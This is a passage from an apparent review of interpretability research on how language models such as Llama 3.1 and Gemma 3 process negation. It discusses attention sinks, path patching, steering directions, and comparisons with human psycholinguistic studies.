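The method relies on a quirk of transformers. A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when nothing earlier in the text is useful to it. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that heads put this spare attention on the first few tokens, which act as "attention sinks". When Llama 2 read a long text with only the most recent 1,024 tokens in view, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens in view as well lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024)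 found sinks throughout the models it examined, and reports that the attention they absorb may add nothing to a head's output.

Sinking a head means letting it attend only to the first token and the current one. The head then carries no information from the rest of the prompt, but it is in something like its normal idle state. On these prompts, an average of 64 to 80 per cent of the final token's attention, across all heads and layers, already went to those two positions. Sinking should therefore disturb the model less than setting a head's output to zero.

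The researchers sank all attention from one layer through the last, and repeated this for every possible starting layer. They also used the logit lens to read off the answer at each layer, which in effect skips both the attention and the MLP layers above it. The table gives the best negation accuracy from each method.

| Model | Layers | Intact model | Attention sunk | Sunk from layer | Logit lens |
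|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 | 59.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 42 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 | 59.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 | 61.6 |

Removing attention from the upper layers made all six models better at negation. Affirmative accuracy had nearly reached its normal level by the layer that was best for negation, so the models could answer affirmative prompts almost as well without the later attention. That attention mostly added a preference for "frog", which was wrong after "not". Zhou and colleagues call the heads responsible shortcut heads because they seem to follow the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the negation cue.

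These figures somewhat overstate the gains, because the researchers chose the best layer after seeing the results. With 162 distinct questions, chance alone can easily move an accuracy near 50 per cent by 4 points, and picking the highest of 30 or 40 results adds to this. The gains of 15 to 21 points in Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo are too large to explain that way, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove this bias.

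A second experiment supports the result for Llama. Zhou and colleagues sank attention in a few neighbouring layers at a time, only at the final position, and scored the model on the version of the test with several answers. Accuracy rose when they sank the layers around 17, and the range of layers with the best result in the table also starts there. Sinking much later layers made little difference.

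The comparison with the logit lens is also informative. For Llama, reading the answer early never gained more than about 3 points, whereas sinking the later attention gained 17. Sinking leaves the later MLP layers running, so these probably do a good deal of the work of turning "not an amphibian" into "dog". (The logit lens can also simply misread vectors from the middle of a network.)

The term "shortcut heads" is more specific than the evidence. The experiments switched off attention in whole layers, each of which has 32 heads in Llama, so it remains unknown which heads favour "frog" or whether they do anything else. An earlier study of a similar problem, *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023), did identify individual heads. The researchers gave models several solved examples with wrong labels, which made the models label new texts wrongly. In the 6-billion-parameter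 model GPT-J, they traced much of the damage to heads in late layers that copied the wrong labels. Removing five of these, about 1 per cent of the model's heads, closed 39 per cent of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, averaged over 14 sets of texts. It barely affected accuracy when the examples were correct.

Sinking a whole layer also removes any heads in it that help. If late heads like those Yan and Jia found contribute to negation, losing them reduces the gain in accuracy. Other components may also have compensated for the loss, as the suppressing heads did when McDougall and colleagues removed heads that copy a name. Llama's 17-point gain is therefore a net result, and may be smaller than the harm done by the shortcut heads alone.

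Even after the best intervention, Llama ranked the wrong answer above the right one on 32.2 per cent of the negated prompts, down from 49.5 per cent. The later attention therefore accounts for about a third of the errors in this test. The rest could come from earlier attention, from MLP layers that associate amphibians with frogs, or from a response to "not" that is too weak to start with.

### An early fall in accuracy during training

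A negation accuracy of about 50 per cent could mean that a model is guessing. It could also mean that the model processes "not", but a bias towards the affirmative answer overrides it about half the time. Zhou and colleagues looked for such a bias in OLMo 2, whose developers published copies of the model saved at many points during training.

Negation accuracy dropped sharply early in training, then rose and levelled off. Random guessing would not explain the drop, which suggests that the model learned to associate amphibians with frogs before "not" had enough influence to change the answer. NeQA showed much the same pattern across model sizes, but in OLMo 2 it appeared within a single model during training, which avoids many of the other differences between large and small models.

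OLMo 2 was already sensitive to negation early on, while its accuracy was still poor. The early drop therefore does not show that "not" had no effect on the model at first.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the shortcut heads formed during this early period. That is plausible, but the accuracy curve would look the same if the bias came from MLP layers. Sinking the later attention in the saved checkpoints would test this directly. If they are right, the intervention should start to help around when accuracy falls.

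### From "not" to an answer

Zhou and colleagues studied how Llama 3.1 reaches its correct answers by tracing the effect of "not" from the word's position to the end of the prompt.

In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", information about "not" first has to reach "amphibian". The researchers collected the internal vectors at the last token of Y (here, "amphibian") for the affirmative and negated prompts. They reduced these vectors to the two directions along which they varied most, then looked for a line separating the two kinds of prompt. By layer 4, the line separated prompts held out from the fitting almost perfectly.

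This shows that the vector at "amphibian" soon differs according to whether "not" or "indeed" came before it. That difference is only weak evidence that the model has processed the negation. In RoBERTa, a classifier could detect a nearby "house" about as well as a nearby "not", so a transformer may well record any recent word in this way. Zhou and colleagues think the vector at this stage may be roughly the sum of one part for "not" and one for Y. The model would then still have to combine the two to work out which answers are suitable.

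To trace how this information reaches the final position, where the model predicts the next word, the researchers used path patching, a variant of activation patching that Wang and colleagues introduced. They ran the negated prompt but replaced the attention output at the final position, in a few neighbouring layers, with the output from the affirmative prompt. They held the attention weights in all other layers fixed and let the MLP outputs change. Then they counted how often the model switched from the right answer to the wrong one.

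Such a switch is ambiguous because the patch both removes information about "not" and adds information from "indeed an amphibian". Sinking the same layers only removes information, so it avoids this ambiguity. In Llama, both methods had their largest effect around layer 14, and Mistral's middle layers gave a similar result. So attention near layer 14 helps Llama respond to "not", while attention only about three layers later hinders that response.

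*How Language Models Compute Negation* found the same order of events in two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It reports that they first merge the negation cue with the part of the prompt that states the relation, such as being the capital of a country, and then carry the result to the final position in the middle to late layers. Both studies are evidence against the idea that "not" acts only as a switch at the very end.

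Zhou and colleagues then used the logit lens to see which words the attention output promoted at the final position. When Y was "gas", it promoted "solid". When Y was "in Asia", it promoted "America", and when Y was "located near the ocean", it promoted "inland". To measure how often this happened across the whole dataset, they took the ten highest-scoring words from each of layers 10 to 18 and had another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, judge which ones fitted "not Y". It found a fitting word in at least one layer for more than 80 per cent of the prompts.

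They did the same with the lowest-scoring words to look for suppression. When Y was "Europe", for example, "Europeans" was among them. The judge found words related to Y for more than 30 per cent of prompts. Both counts were highest at layer 14, where the interventions also had the largest effect. Zhou and colleagues concluded from the difference between 80 and 30 per cent that the models use both methods and that construction contributes more.

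The last step runs through the MLP layers. If $u_{\text{dog}}$ and $u_{\text{frog}}$ are the vectors that the unembedding matrix uses to score the two answers, then a component with output $x$ on prompt $P$ favours "dog" over "frog" by

$$C(x, P) = \mathrm{LN}(x) \cdot (u_{\text{dog}} - u_{\text{frog}})$$

where LN is the rescaling just before the end. Subtracting the affirmative result from the negated one, $C(x, P_{-}) - C(x, P_{+})$, gives the part of this preference that depends on "not". The researchers also compared the normal negated run with one in which they had sunk the attention. The MLP layers that stood out in both comparisons lay roughly between layers 17 and 25, after the important attention near layer 14.

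To see what those layers contributed, they split the layers' outputs into sparse autoencoder features and looked at the words each feature promoted. For "not gases at room temperature", a feature in layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver". For "not biodegradable", another promoted "plastic" and "trash". For operating systems that are not open source, a feature in layer 21 promoted "Windows". On this account, attention supplies a general concept such as "solid", and the MLP layers turn it into specific answers.

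### Does construction really dominate?

The figure of 80 per cent is a generous count. Ten words from each of nine layers makes 90 words per prompt, and a single match was enough. Suppose that the judge found a spurious match in 16 per cent of layers, independently of one another. The share of prompts with at least one match would then be

$$1 - 0.84^{9} \approx 0.79$$

That is nearly the reported figure, without any real construction. False matches are a reasonable worry because people find meaning in noise. When Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for themes in the top words of random vectors, the students linked 16 per cent of the words to some theme for GPT-2 and 23 per cent for another model. Their task was easier than the one here because any theme counted.

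The matches are probably not all spurious, because they peak at layer 14 and false matches should be spread fairly evenly over the layers. But we can't tell from the peak how many of the 80 per cent are real. The judge was told to exclude weak or speculative links, yet the worked example in its instructions accepted "commercial" and "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". A simple control would be to have the judge look for "not Y" words in the outputs from affirmative prompts, or to pair each set of words with the wrong Y.

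False matches would also favour construction over suppression. Far more words fit "not in Europe" than "in Europe", and the judge could accept anything that strongly implied "not Y" or was incompatible with Y. Even with random lists of words, the judge would probably have found more evidence of construction than of suppression.

Another possibility is that suppression is harder to see with the logit lens. Zhou and colleagues could make little sense of the words that their MLP features demoted most, and took this as further support for construction. But *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes many neurons that lower the scores of a group of related words. The logit lens can detect suppression of this kind, so the low count is at least some evidence that it is rare in Llama's attention outputs.

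A model could also suppress a word by not raising its score. If a head normally retrieves "frog" and "not" makes it attend elsewhere, "frog" gets a lower score than it otherwise would. But no component lowers its score directly, so "frog" never appears among the demoted words. *How Language Models Compute Negation* reports a similar process in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, where negation reduces the later layers' attention to the subject of the question. Yoon and colleagues also give weaker retrieval a central role in Gemma 3. The path-patching experiment on Llama would tend to miss this process too, because it held the attention weights in the other layers fixed. A fairer comparison would measure how much each word's score changes between the affirmative and negated prompts, and in which direction.

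The evidence from the MLP features is thin. Zhou and colleagues examined roughly 50 features for each of about 20 prompts and found 13 readable features that promoted suitable words, across 8 prompts. For the other prompts, the features made no sense or the autoencoder had failed to capture the part of the vector that mattered. The researchers also picked features that favoured the right answer over the wrong one, which made suitable words more likely to appear. If the right answer is "Windows", a feature that promotes "Windows" will rank high. The features do provide a plausible example of how the final step could work in some cases.

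Many of the clearest examples have a natural opposite, such as "solid" for "gas" and "inland" for "near the ocean". People also write "not biodegradable" about plastic so often that a model could learn the phrase as a unit. Llama could handle such cases by using "not" to turn on an antonym head like those Elhelo and Geva describe. This would truly combine "not" with a concept, but only in a limited way. A model that treated "not a gas" as "solid" would do well on these prompts but fail on "Water at room temperature is not a gas", which implies only that the water is solid or liquid.

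"Amphibian" has no common opposite. "Mammal", "bird" and "fish" are equally good alternatives, so the model would have to represent either what they have in common or just one of them. Separating the prompts by whether Y has a common opposite would show how far construction extends beyond antonyms. The dataset also covers only explicit cues such as "not", "no" and "cannot", so it doesn't show whether Llama handles "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody" the same way.

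## Gemma 3: why a model answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain

Unlike the amphibian prompts, the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" negates a stored fact, so a model has to avoid the city that the rest of the question points to. Yoon and colleagues tested eight models on questions like this and traced the effect of the negation cue inside four of them. Most of their detailed results come from Gemma 3 12B, a 12-billion-parameter model that Google trained as an assistant.

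They conclude that Gemma repeats "Madrid" when "not" doesn't weaken its retrieval of that answer enough, and that it makes the same kind of mistake when the alternative it usually gives, such as "Paris", is the answer to avoid. The experiments give good evidence that Gemma responds to "not" in much the same way across questions, but the evidence about what each component contributes is more mixed.

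### How often models repeat the answer

Yoon and colleagues used fixed grammatical rules to insert "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing benchmarks. PopQA contains trivia questions, and RippleEdits contains unfinished statements such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is". PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds test reasoning about made-up people, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small OpenAI model, then checked whether each negated question was grammatical and clear, and whether it denied the whole original claim. Of 126,756 pairs of original and negated questions, 105,048 passed. Most of the rejected pairs used "never", which adds a meaning about time. For example, "What is never the capital of India?" seems to be about all of history.

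The researchers counted only pairs in which a model had answered the original question correctly. Luna, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether the answer to the negated question meant the same as the original one. On a sample of cases, it agreed with the majority of three people 98 per cent of the time. The table gives the percentage of negated questions on which each model repeated its original answer.

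| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | PhantomWiki | SynthWorlds | GQA | PTR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 33.6 | 65.0 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 60.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 68.9 | 49.6 | 57.7 | 41.7 | 55.6 | 52.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31.8 | 55.2 | 29.9 | 57.1 | 22.5 | 27.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 44.6 | 47.5 | 36.7 | 75.5 | 44.8 | 33.8 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7 | 86.5 | 73.2 | 67.8 | – | – | 71.1 |
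| OLMo 3 7B | 43.8 | 68.0 | 34.7 | 69.5 | – | – | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44.7 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 68.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 52.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.7 | 49.0 | 33.0 | 65.1 | 26.3 | 31.4 | 39.7 |

Repetition was lower in larger Gemma models, which agrees with Kim and colleagues' findings in Llama. SynthWorlds looks hardest for most models, but its column is the least reliable because it contributes only 840 pairs, about half of them for testing, and questions that a model got wrong in their original form are also excluded.

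When the models did change their answers, between 87 and 98 per cent of the new answers belonged to the same category as the old one, such as a city for a city. The researchers did not check whether the new answers were true. This hardly matters for capitals, since any other city is correct, but if a footballer was also a coach, "coach" would be a wrong answer when the model is asked what his occupation is not.

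Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before answering. This matters because training a model to reason at length greatly reduced repetition in Kim and colleagues' test. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6*, GPT-5.6 models reason at medium effort by default, and developers can change the setting or turn reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5* lists thinking as on by default. If Yoon and colleagues kept these defaults, both models often repeated the answer even though they could reason first, which would be a more serious failure than repeating it in an immediate answer. If they turned reasoning off, the figures describe only immediate answers.

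The table does not include the strongest models, so it is a poor guide to how often the best current systems make this mistake. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* places Luna at roughly the level of the "nano" models in earlier GPT-5 families, and OpenAI sells two more capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Sol. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and now classes it as a legacy model. Its newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 always have thinking switched on.

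### Confident answers and favourite answers

The open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it, as measured by the probability they gave its tokens, though the strength of this pattern varied by model. Yoon and colleagues consider this significant because a model that used its knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude should, like a person, exclude it most reliably when it is most certain of it.

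A limited effect of "not" would explain the pattern, as with the famous names in Kim and colleagues' test. If "not" always reduced the original answer's logit lead over the best alternative by 5, a lead of 3 would become a deficit of 2, but a lead of 8 would only shrink to 3.

Yoon and colleagues call a model's tendency to default to one answer under negation its negation bias. Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer 65.8 per cent of the time when that was also its most common answer under negation, and 46.8 per cent of the time when it was not. Repetition was more frequent when the two answers matched in 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark.

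Part of that difference may come from how the researchers identified the most common answer. They counted all of a model's answers to the same negated questions, including repetitions. An answer that a model often repeats is therefore more likely to rank first, even if the model never offers it as an alternative. Counting only the questions for which the answer would be correct would avoid this problem. Still, experiments on Gemma's internal vectors suggest that Gemma does have favourite answers, because "not" boosts the same candidates when the original answers differ.

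### The route from "not" to the answer

To trace the effect of "not" in Gemma 3 12B, the researchers used only the 1,540 pairs in which the model had given a suitable alternative. This part of the study therefore describes how Gemma handles negation when it succeeds.

They divided each prompt into groups of tokens. In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "Spain" determines the original answer, "the capital of" sets the category, and the model forms its prediction at the final token. The researchers isolated the part of the attention output that came from one group and replaced it with the matching part from the paired prompt. They did this in four neighbouring layers at a time and measured the effect with the gap

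$$g(x) = \log P(\text{Paris} \mid x) - \log P(\text{Madrid} \mid x)$$

where "Paris" stands for the model's own answer to the negated question. If $x$ is the original prompt, $x^{\text{neg}}$ the negated one and $g^{\text{int}}$ the gap after an intervention on the negated prompt, then the share of the effect of "not" that the intervention undoes is

$$\frac{g(x^{\text{neg}}) - g^{\text{int}}}{g(x^{\text{neg}}) - g(x)}$$

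If the gap is −6 for the original prompt and 2 for the negated one, an intervention that lowers the second gap to 0.4 undoes 20 per cent of the effect, although "Paris" is still slightly ahead. The table gives the largest effect for each path in Gemma 3 12B, with layers counted from zero.

| Path | Layers | Share of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to the category words | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| category words to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
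| other words to the final token | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| "Spain" to the final token | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| "not" directly to the final token | – | 1.3% |

"Not" apparently changes the vectors at category words such as "the capital of" in early layers, and these and other words affect the final token in much later layers. Almost nothing passes directly from "not" to the final token. The experiments tested each path separately, so they don't prove that the same information travels along the whole chain. In the middle layers, the other words also matter as much as the category words.

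In prompts such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", the word "not" comes after the words that set the category, so it cannot change their vectors and must act by a different route. The averages include such prompts, so they may understate how much "not" affects the category words in ordinary questions.

The path from "Spain" works differently. Further tests showed that "not" affects this path mainly by reducing the attention that heads at the final token give to that word, and to a much smaller extent by changing the vector at "Spain". The information that leads to "Madrid" is still present in the vector, but the model uses it less.

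*How Language Models Compute Negation*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found the same order of events, with no single late switch, and the same reduced attention to words like "Spain". Because the studies agree, these are the best-supported findings about negation in Gemma 3.

### One direction for many questions

By the time "not" affects the final token, the model could already have chosen "Paris", or it could have only a general signal to answer differently. To find out which, Yoon and colleagues subtracted the final token's vector in each original prompt from its vector in the negated prompt. They averaged these differences to get a negation direction, then compared each difference with it.

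At layer 22, the average cosine similarity was 0.853, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Squaring this figure suggests that the common direction accounts for roughly 73 per cent of the squared length of a typical change, while the other 27 per cent varies from question to question. Because the change is so similar for questions with different answers, it can't mostly be a choice of "Paris" in one case and "blue" in another. But the part that varies could still contain information about what to exclude.

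Almost any added word might shift the vectors in a consistent way, and Yoon and colleagues report no comparison with a harmless word such as "really". Their removal test is therefore better evidence that the direction matters. They subtracted the average change from the final token's vector,

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \beta d$$

where $d$ is the average change and $\beta$ sets how much of it to remove. In Gemma 3 12B, this brought back the original answer in up to 48.6 per cent of cases. With $\beta = 1$ at layer 24, the figure was 41.8 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent when the researchers reran the prompts without the intervention. The outputs of later attention and MLP layers also moved back towards their values on the original prompt.

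The result also held well in the smaller Gemma 3 4B, where removal raised the share of original answers from 13.8 to 40.1 per cent. Removal at layer 24 made almost no difference in Llama 3.1 (19.6 and 19.7 per cent) and raised the share in Qwen3.5 only from 1.1 to 11.6 per cent. Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama, whose gap responded most at layer 13. In a follow-up on the two factual benchmarks, the intervention continued while the model wrote its answer. Removal at layer 14 then undid 21 per cent of the effect of "not" in Llama, where Zhou and colleagues also found that attention around layer 14 mattered most. Removal at layer 16 undid only 5 per cent in Qwen. A single direction therefore explains a good part of the response to "not" in Gemma, and perhaps in Llama, but little of it in Qwen.

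### Less "Madrid", more cities, and a stock alternative

Yoon and colleagues next looked for the later components that turn this signal into an answer. They ranked attention heads by how much "not" changed their attention weights. For the 353,280 MLP neurons after layer 24, they used a quick estimate in place of patching each one. If "not" changes a neuron's activation by $\Delta m$, its score is

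$$\Delta m \cdot \frac{\partial g}{\partial m}$$

which is the change in activation times the sensitivity of the gap to that activation. The top 1 per cent of neurons accounted for 39.7 per cent of the total positive score. The changes in attention were much more spread out, with the top 1 per cent of heads accounting for only 4.1 per cent.

The researchers use these rankings and the words that the components promote to identify three changes under negation. Some heads weaken the retrieval of "Madrid", other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city, and some neurons promote particular cities. The next table shows the effects of changing the components' values on the negated prompt in Gemma 3 12B. The middle columns give changes in natural log-probability, and a negative share means that the effect of "not" grew.

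| Intervention | Original answer | Alternative | Share of the effect undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore what head L31H13 takes from "Spain" | +0.129 | −0.028 | 0.8% |
| Restore five heads | +3.438 | −2.336 | 21.4% |
| Restore 256 neurons | +4.053 | −2.467 | 24.7% |
| Restore the heads and the neurons | +4.937 | −4.548 | 35.2% |
| Double the neurons' response to "not" | −8.259 | −1.057 | −28.2% |

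Restoring randomly chosen heads from the same layers undid only 2.1 per cent of the effect, and random neurons only 0.1 per cent, so the selected components matter. They also seem to act on the shared signal. In a test on 612 factual pairs, removing the negation direction brought back the original answer in 56.6 per cent of cases. Then giving the selected heads and neurons the values they normally have after "not" reduced that share to 17.4 per cent. Still, restoring all of these components undoes only about a third of the effect, so much of the response must come from elsewhere.

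The evidence for weaker retrieval is uneven. L31H13, head 13 in layer 31, takes much less from "Spain" after "not", but restoring what it normally takes made "Madrid" only about 14 per cent more probable. The larger result for five heads doesn't isolate retrieval, because the researchers restored everything those heads take from the prompt, and they link two of the five to the answer category. In the more convincing path experiment, restoring what all heads in layers 28 to 31 take from "Spain" undid 15.6 per cent of the effect.

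The account of the category heads is harder to accept. A head that promoted cities in general would promote both "Madrid" and "Paris", so removing its output should make both less probable. When the researchers removed the output of L25H8, one of their main examples, the original answer became about four times more probable and the alternative about 40 per cent less probable. L25H8 also supported suitable candidates slightly less after "not" than before it. This head therefore works against the original answer in particular, though it may do other things too. A better example is L26H3, which promoted words such as "color" and "pigment" when a question was about colour.

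The neurons help to select a candidate. Restoring their original values weakened the model's chosen alternative relative to other members of the category, and strengthening their response had the opposite effect. But doubling the response made the original answer nearly 4,000 times less probable and the alternative about three times less probable. "Paris" gained on "Madrid" mainly because "Madrid" became so much less probable. In Gemma, these neurons seem to suppress the original answer at least as much as they promote an alternative, whereas Zhou and colleagues thought that constructing "not Y" contributed more than suppression in Llama and Mistral.

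The signal at the final token may be general, but the neurons that respond to it often differ between kinds of question. Only about 21.5 per cent of the 256 highest-scoring neurons for a particular relation, such as a person's occupation, were also among the 256 that scored highest overall.

### The category stays and the candidate changes

Another experiment looked at the combined result in the residual stream. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a method that learns a small set of directions in which swapping values between two prompts produces a chosen change in the answer. With the directions in a matrix $U$, the swap is

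$$\tilde h(x) = h(x) + UU^{\top}\left[h(x') - h(x)\right]$$

so only the part of the vector along those directions changes. For example, swapping values from "What is the capital of France?" into "What is the capital of Spain?" should shift the answer from "Madrid" towards "Paris". The researchers learned one four-dimensional subspace for each category that controls the choice of candidate in this way, and another that controls which category the answer comes from. They used only prompts without negation to do so.

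These subspaces worked on new prompts. In Gemma 3 12B, swapping values in the candidate subspaces moved the preference between two answers by 32 to 38 per cent of the full difference between the prompts, while random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. Swapping values in the category subspace strongly changed the preferred category but had little effect on the choice between two answers from the same category.

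Negation left the vectors' positions in the category subspace largely intact but changed their positions in the candidate subspaces. Within a category, these changes pointed in a similar direction even when the original answers differed, and favoured the answer the model gives most often under negation.

This is evidence against the simple explanation that the model identifies "Madrid" and moves away from it. Moving away from "Madrid" should require a different change from moving away from "Paris", but "not" seems to push towards the same favoured answer in both cases. A model can do this without representing "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" as false. However, the candidate subspaces capture only about a third of the difference between two answers in Gemma 3 12B, and their effect in Llama was weaker, at 9 to 14 per cent. Information about which answer to exclude could lie outside these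 subspaces.

### When the response is too weak

To explain the failures, Yoon and colleagues compared them with successes on 1,272 factual pairs. The attention head L31H13 responded to "not" in both groups. With negation, its attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36.3 to 8.6 per cent in successes, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 per cent in failures. The same pattern appeared within the 150 questions that Gemma got right with one negation cue and wrong with another, which suggests that question difficulty alone doesn't explain the difference. For these questions, the head's attention after negation was 8.5 per cent in the successful versions and 16.2 per cent in the unsuccessful ones.

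Gemma therefore doesn't simply ignore "not" when it repeats an answer. A weaker response would also be consistent with Gemma sometimes treating "not" in an odd question as a mistake, because the reason for the weaker response can't be determined from L31H13.

The researchers then tried to repair failures by strengthening the response. In each model they removed everything that five heads take from words like "Spain", doubled the response of the 256 selected neurons, or did both. The models had originally repeated the answer in every case, so each figure below would be 100 per cent without an intervention.

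| Model | Heads: still repeated | Neurons: still repeated | Both: still repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 84.2% | 75.8% | 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.9% | 58.6% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2% | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 91.7% | 60.0% | 54.3% |

In Gemma 3 12B, removing all of what the five heads retrieve from "Spain" corrected only about one failure in twenty, and it added almost nothing once the neurons' response was strengthened. Incomplete weakening of these heads is therefore a small part of the problem, even though L31H13 is the clearest sign of it. Doubling the neurons' response made much more difference, but that response strongly suppresses the original answer, so doubling it should often change the answer whatever caused the failure. The measure also counts any different answer as an improvement, including an unsuitable one.

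A further test went against part of the explanation. If the model answers "Madrid" because it retrieves it too strongly, the selected heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. Yoon and colleagues removed what these heads take from "Spain" and measured how far the probability of the answer to the original question fell. In Gemma 3 12B the drop was 0.084 in successes and 0.047 in failures, a difference well within the margin of error. In Gemma 3 4B it was clearly smaller in failures. Negation is less likely to change a confident answer, but the source of the extra support is unknown.

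Zhou and colleagues blame attention in the late layers that favours the original answer despite "not", whereas Yoon and colleagues blame a response to "not" that is too weak. The explanations overlap, because a late head that keeps reading from "Spain" could count either as a shortcut or as a retrieval head that "not" did not suppress enough. Zhou and colleagues corrected about a third of Llama's errors by cutting off all attention in the late layers, while Yoon and colleagues corrected 3 per cent by removing one kind of input to five heads. The tests and the versions of Llama differed, but the harmful attention may well involve many more heads than these five.

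The workshop study suggests a more general reason for the failures, arguing that models have sufficient access to the negation cue but that the cue has to modify several stages of fact recall. This fits the long route from "not" to the answer and the partial effect of each intervention. Researchers could test this directly by comparing failures stage by stage to find where the effect of "not" first falls short.

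### Do people retrieve "Madrid" first?

Yoon and colleagues contrast this process with human understanding. In the account they draw on, a person first thinks of what the sentence denies, here "Madrid", and then uses it to work out what to exclude. Gemma instead retrieves "Madrid" less. The evidence they cite for the human account includes Fischler and colleagues' brain recordings, in which "not" did not affect the early response.

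Several other experiments support this account of people. *Grasping the Alternative* describes an eye-tracking study in which adults heard negated sentences with only two possible referents. They looked first at the referent the sentence ruled out, then at the other. Similarly, according to *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, the instruction "not right" first produces slight activity in the motor cortex for a movement to the right, followed by activity for the correct movement. In a related task, the tendency to activate the forbidden response slowed people down or made them err even after extensive practice.

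Other findings suggest that people can skip this step. In *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing*, Vanek, Matić Škorić and colleagues (2024) showed listeners two pictures, such as a whole coconut and a broken one, and then played a sentence while the screen was blank. Among 42 Croatian speakers who heard the equivalent of "The monkey didn't break the coconut", an average of 57 per cent of looks went to where the whole coconut had been and 44 per cent to where the broken one had been. Listeners didn't look towards the broken coconut first, although the two-step account predicts that they would. Their preference for the correct picture emerged an estimated 1.8 seconds later than with affirmative sentences, but the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

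Brain measurements also conflict. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* used magnetic brain stimulation while people read about actions. It found no sign that readers simulated a negated action 500 to 700 milliseconds after it appeared, when the two-step account predicts they should. Context may explain some of the disagreement. *"Looking at" Negation* reports that people can process a negated sentence faster than an affirmative one in a suitable context, although some studies still found a delay. Context also made a difference in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's experiment, which Yoon and colleagues cite for the two-step account. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the steps need not be strictly sequential.

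Suppression also appears in research on how people process negation. In the two-step account, a person eventually deactivates the picture of what the sentence denies. *Brain Inhibitory Mechanisms Are Involved in the Processing of Sentential Negation* links negation to brain rhythms associated with inhibition, regardless of the sentence's topic. *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues, 2024) reports a partial change that somewhat resembles Gemma's. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024), in *"Not" in the brain and behavior*, explain that people in this study first interpreted a negated adjective as if it were affirmative, then shifted towards the opposite meaning without fully reaching it.

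The clearest difference is that people can normally avoid saying "Madrid", though Yoon and colleagues did not test people on their questions. Most of the human experiments asked participants to judge sentences, look at pictures or press buttons, none of which requires them to name another city. The order of a network's layers is also only loosely comparable to the seconds a person takes to understand a sentence. A model that writes out its reasoning can follow the two steps literally, as the retrained model in Kim and colleagues' study did.

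## Negation directions that work across languages

Yoon and colleagues computed Gemma's negation direction from English questions, so it could represent negation in general or only the effect of a few English words. Translating the questions can show which, because languages negate differently. English usually puts "not" after an auxiliary verb, Vietnamese puts "không" before the verb, French puts "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Chinese often uses "不" (bù). If a direction computed from one language also controls negation in the others, it can't depend on one word.

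Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, ran this test on six open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that adds or removes negation during translation, and the direction usually worked across languages. This is good evidence that the models represent negation abstractly, but much weaker evidence that they determine whether a negated claim is true.

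### Computing the direction

The experiment used pairs of short sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". An OpenAI model wrote 350 pairs in each of the four languages. Nguyen and colleagues used 150 pairs to compute the direction, 100 to choose settings and 100 for the final test. Each negated verb or adjective appeared in only one of these groups.

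For each pair, they took the residual stream at the word that "not" applies to, here "finish", and subtracted the affirmative vector from the negated one. The negation direction is the average of these differences over the $N = 150$ pairs:

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{\text{neg}} - h_i^{\text{pos}}\right)$$

Both sentences in a pair are about finishing a chapter, so the subtraction removes most of what they share and leaves the effect of "not". While the model translated a new sentence, the researchers added a multiple of this direction to the vector at every token of the sentence, in one layer:

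$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive $\alpha$ should make the model translate "He is happy with the price" as if it were "He is not happy with the price", and a negative $\alpha$ should do the reverse.

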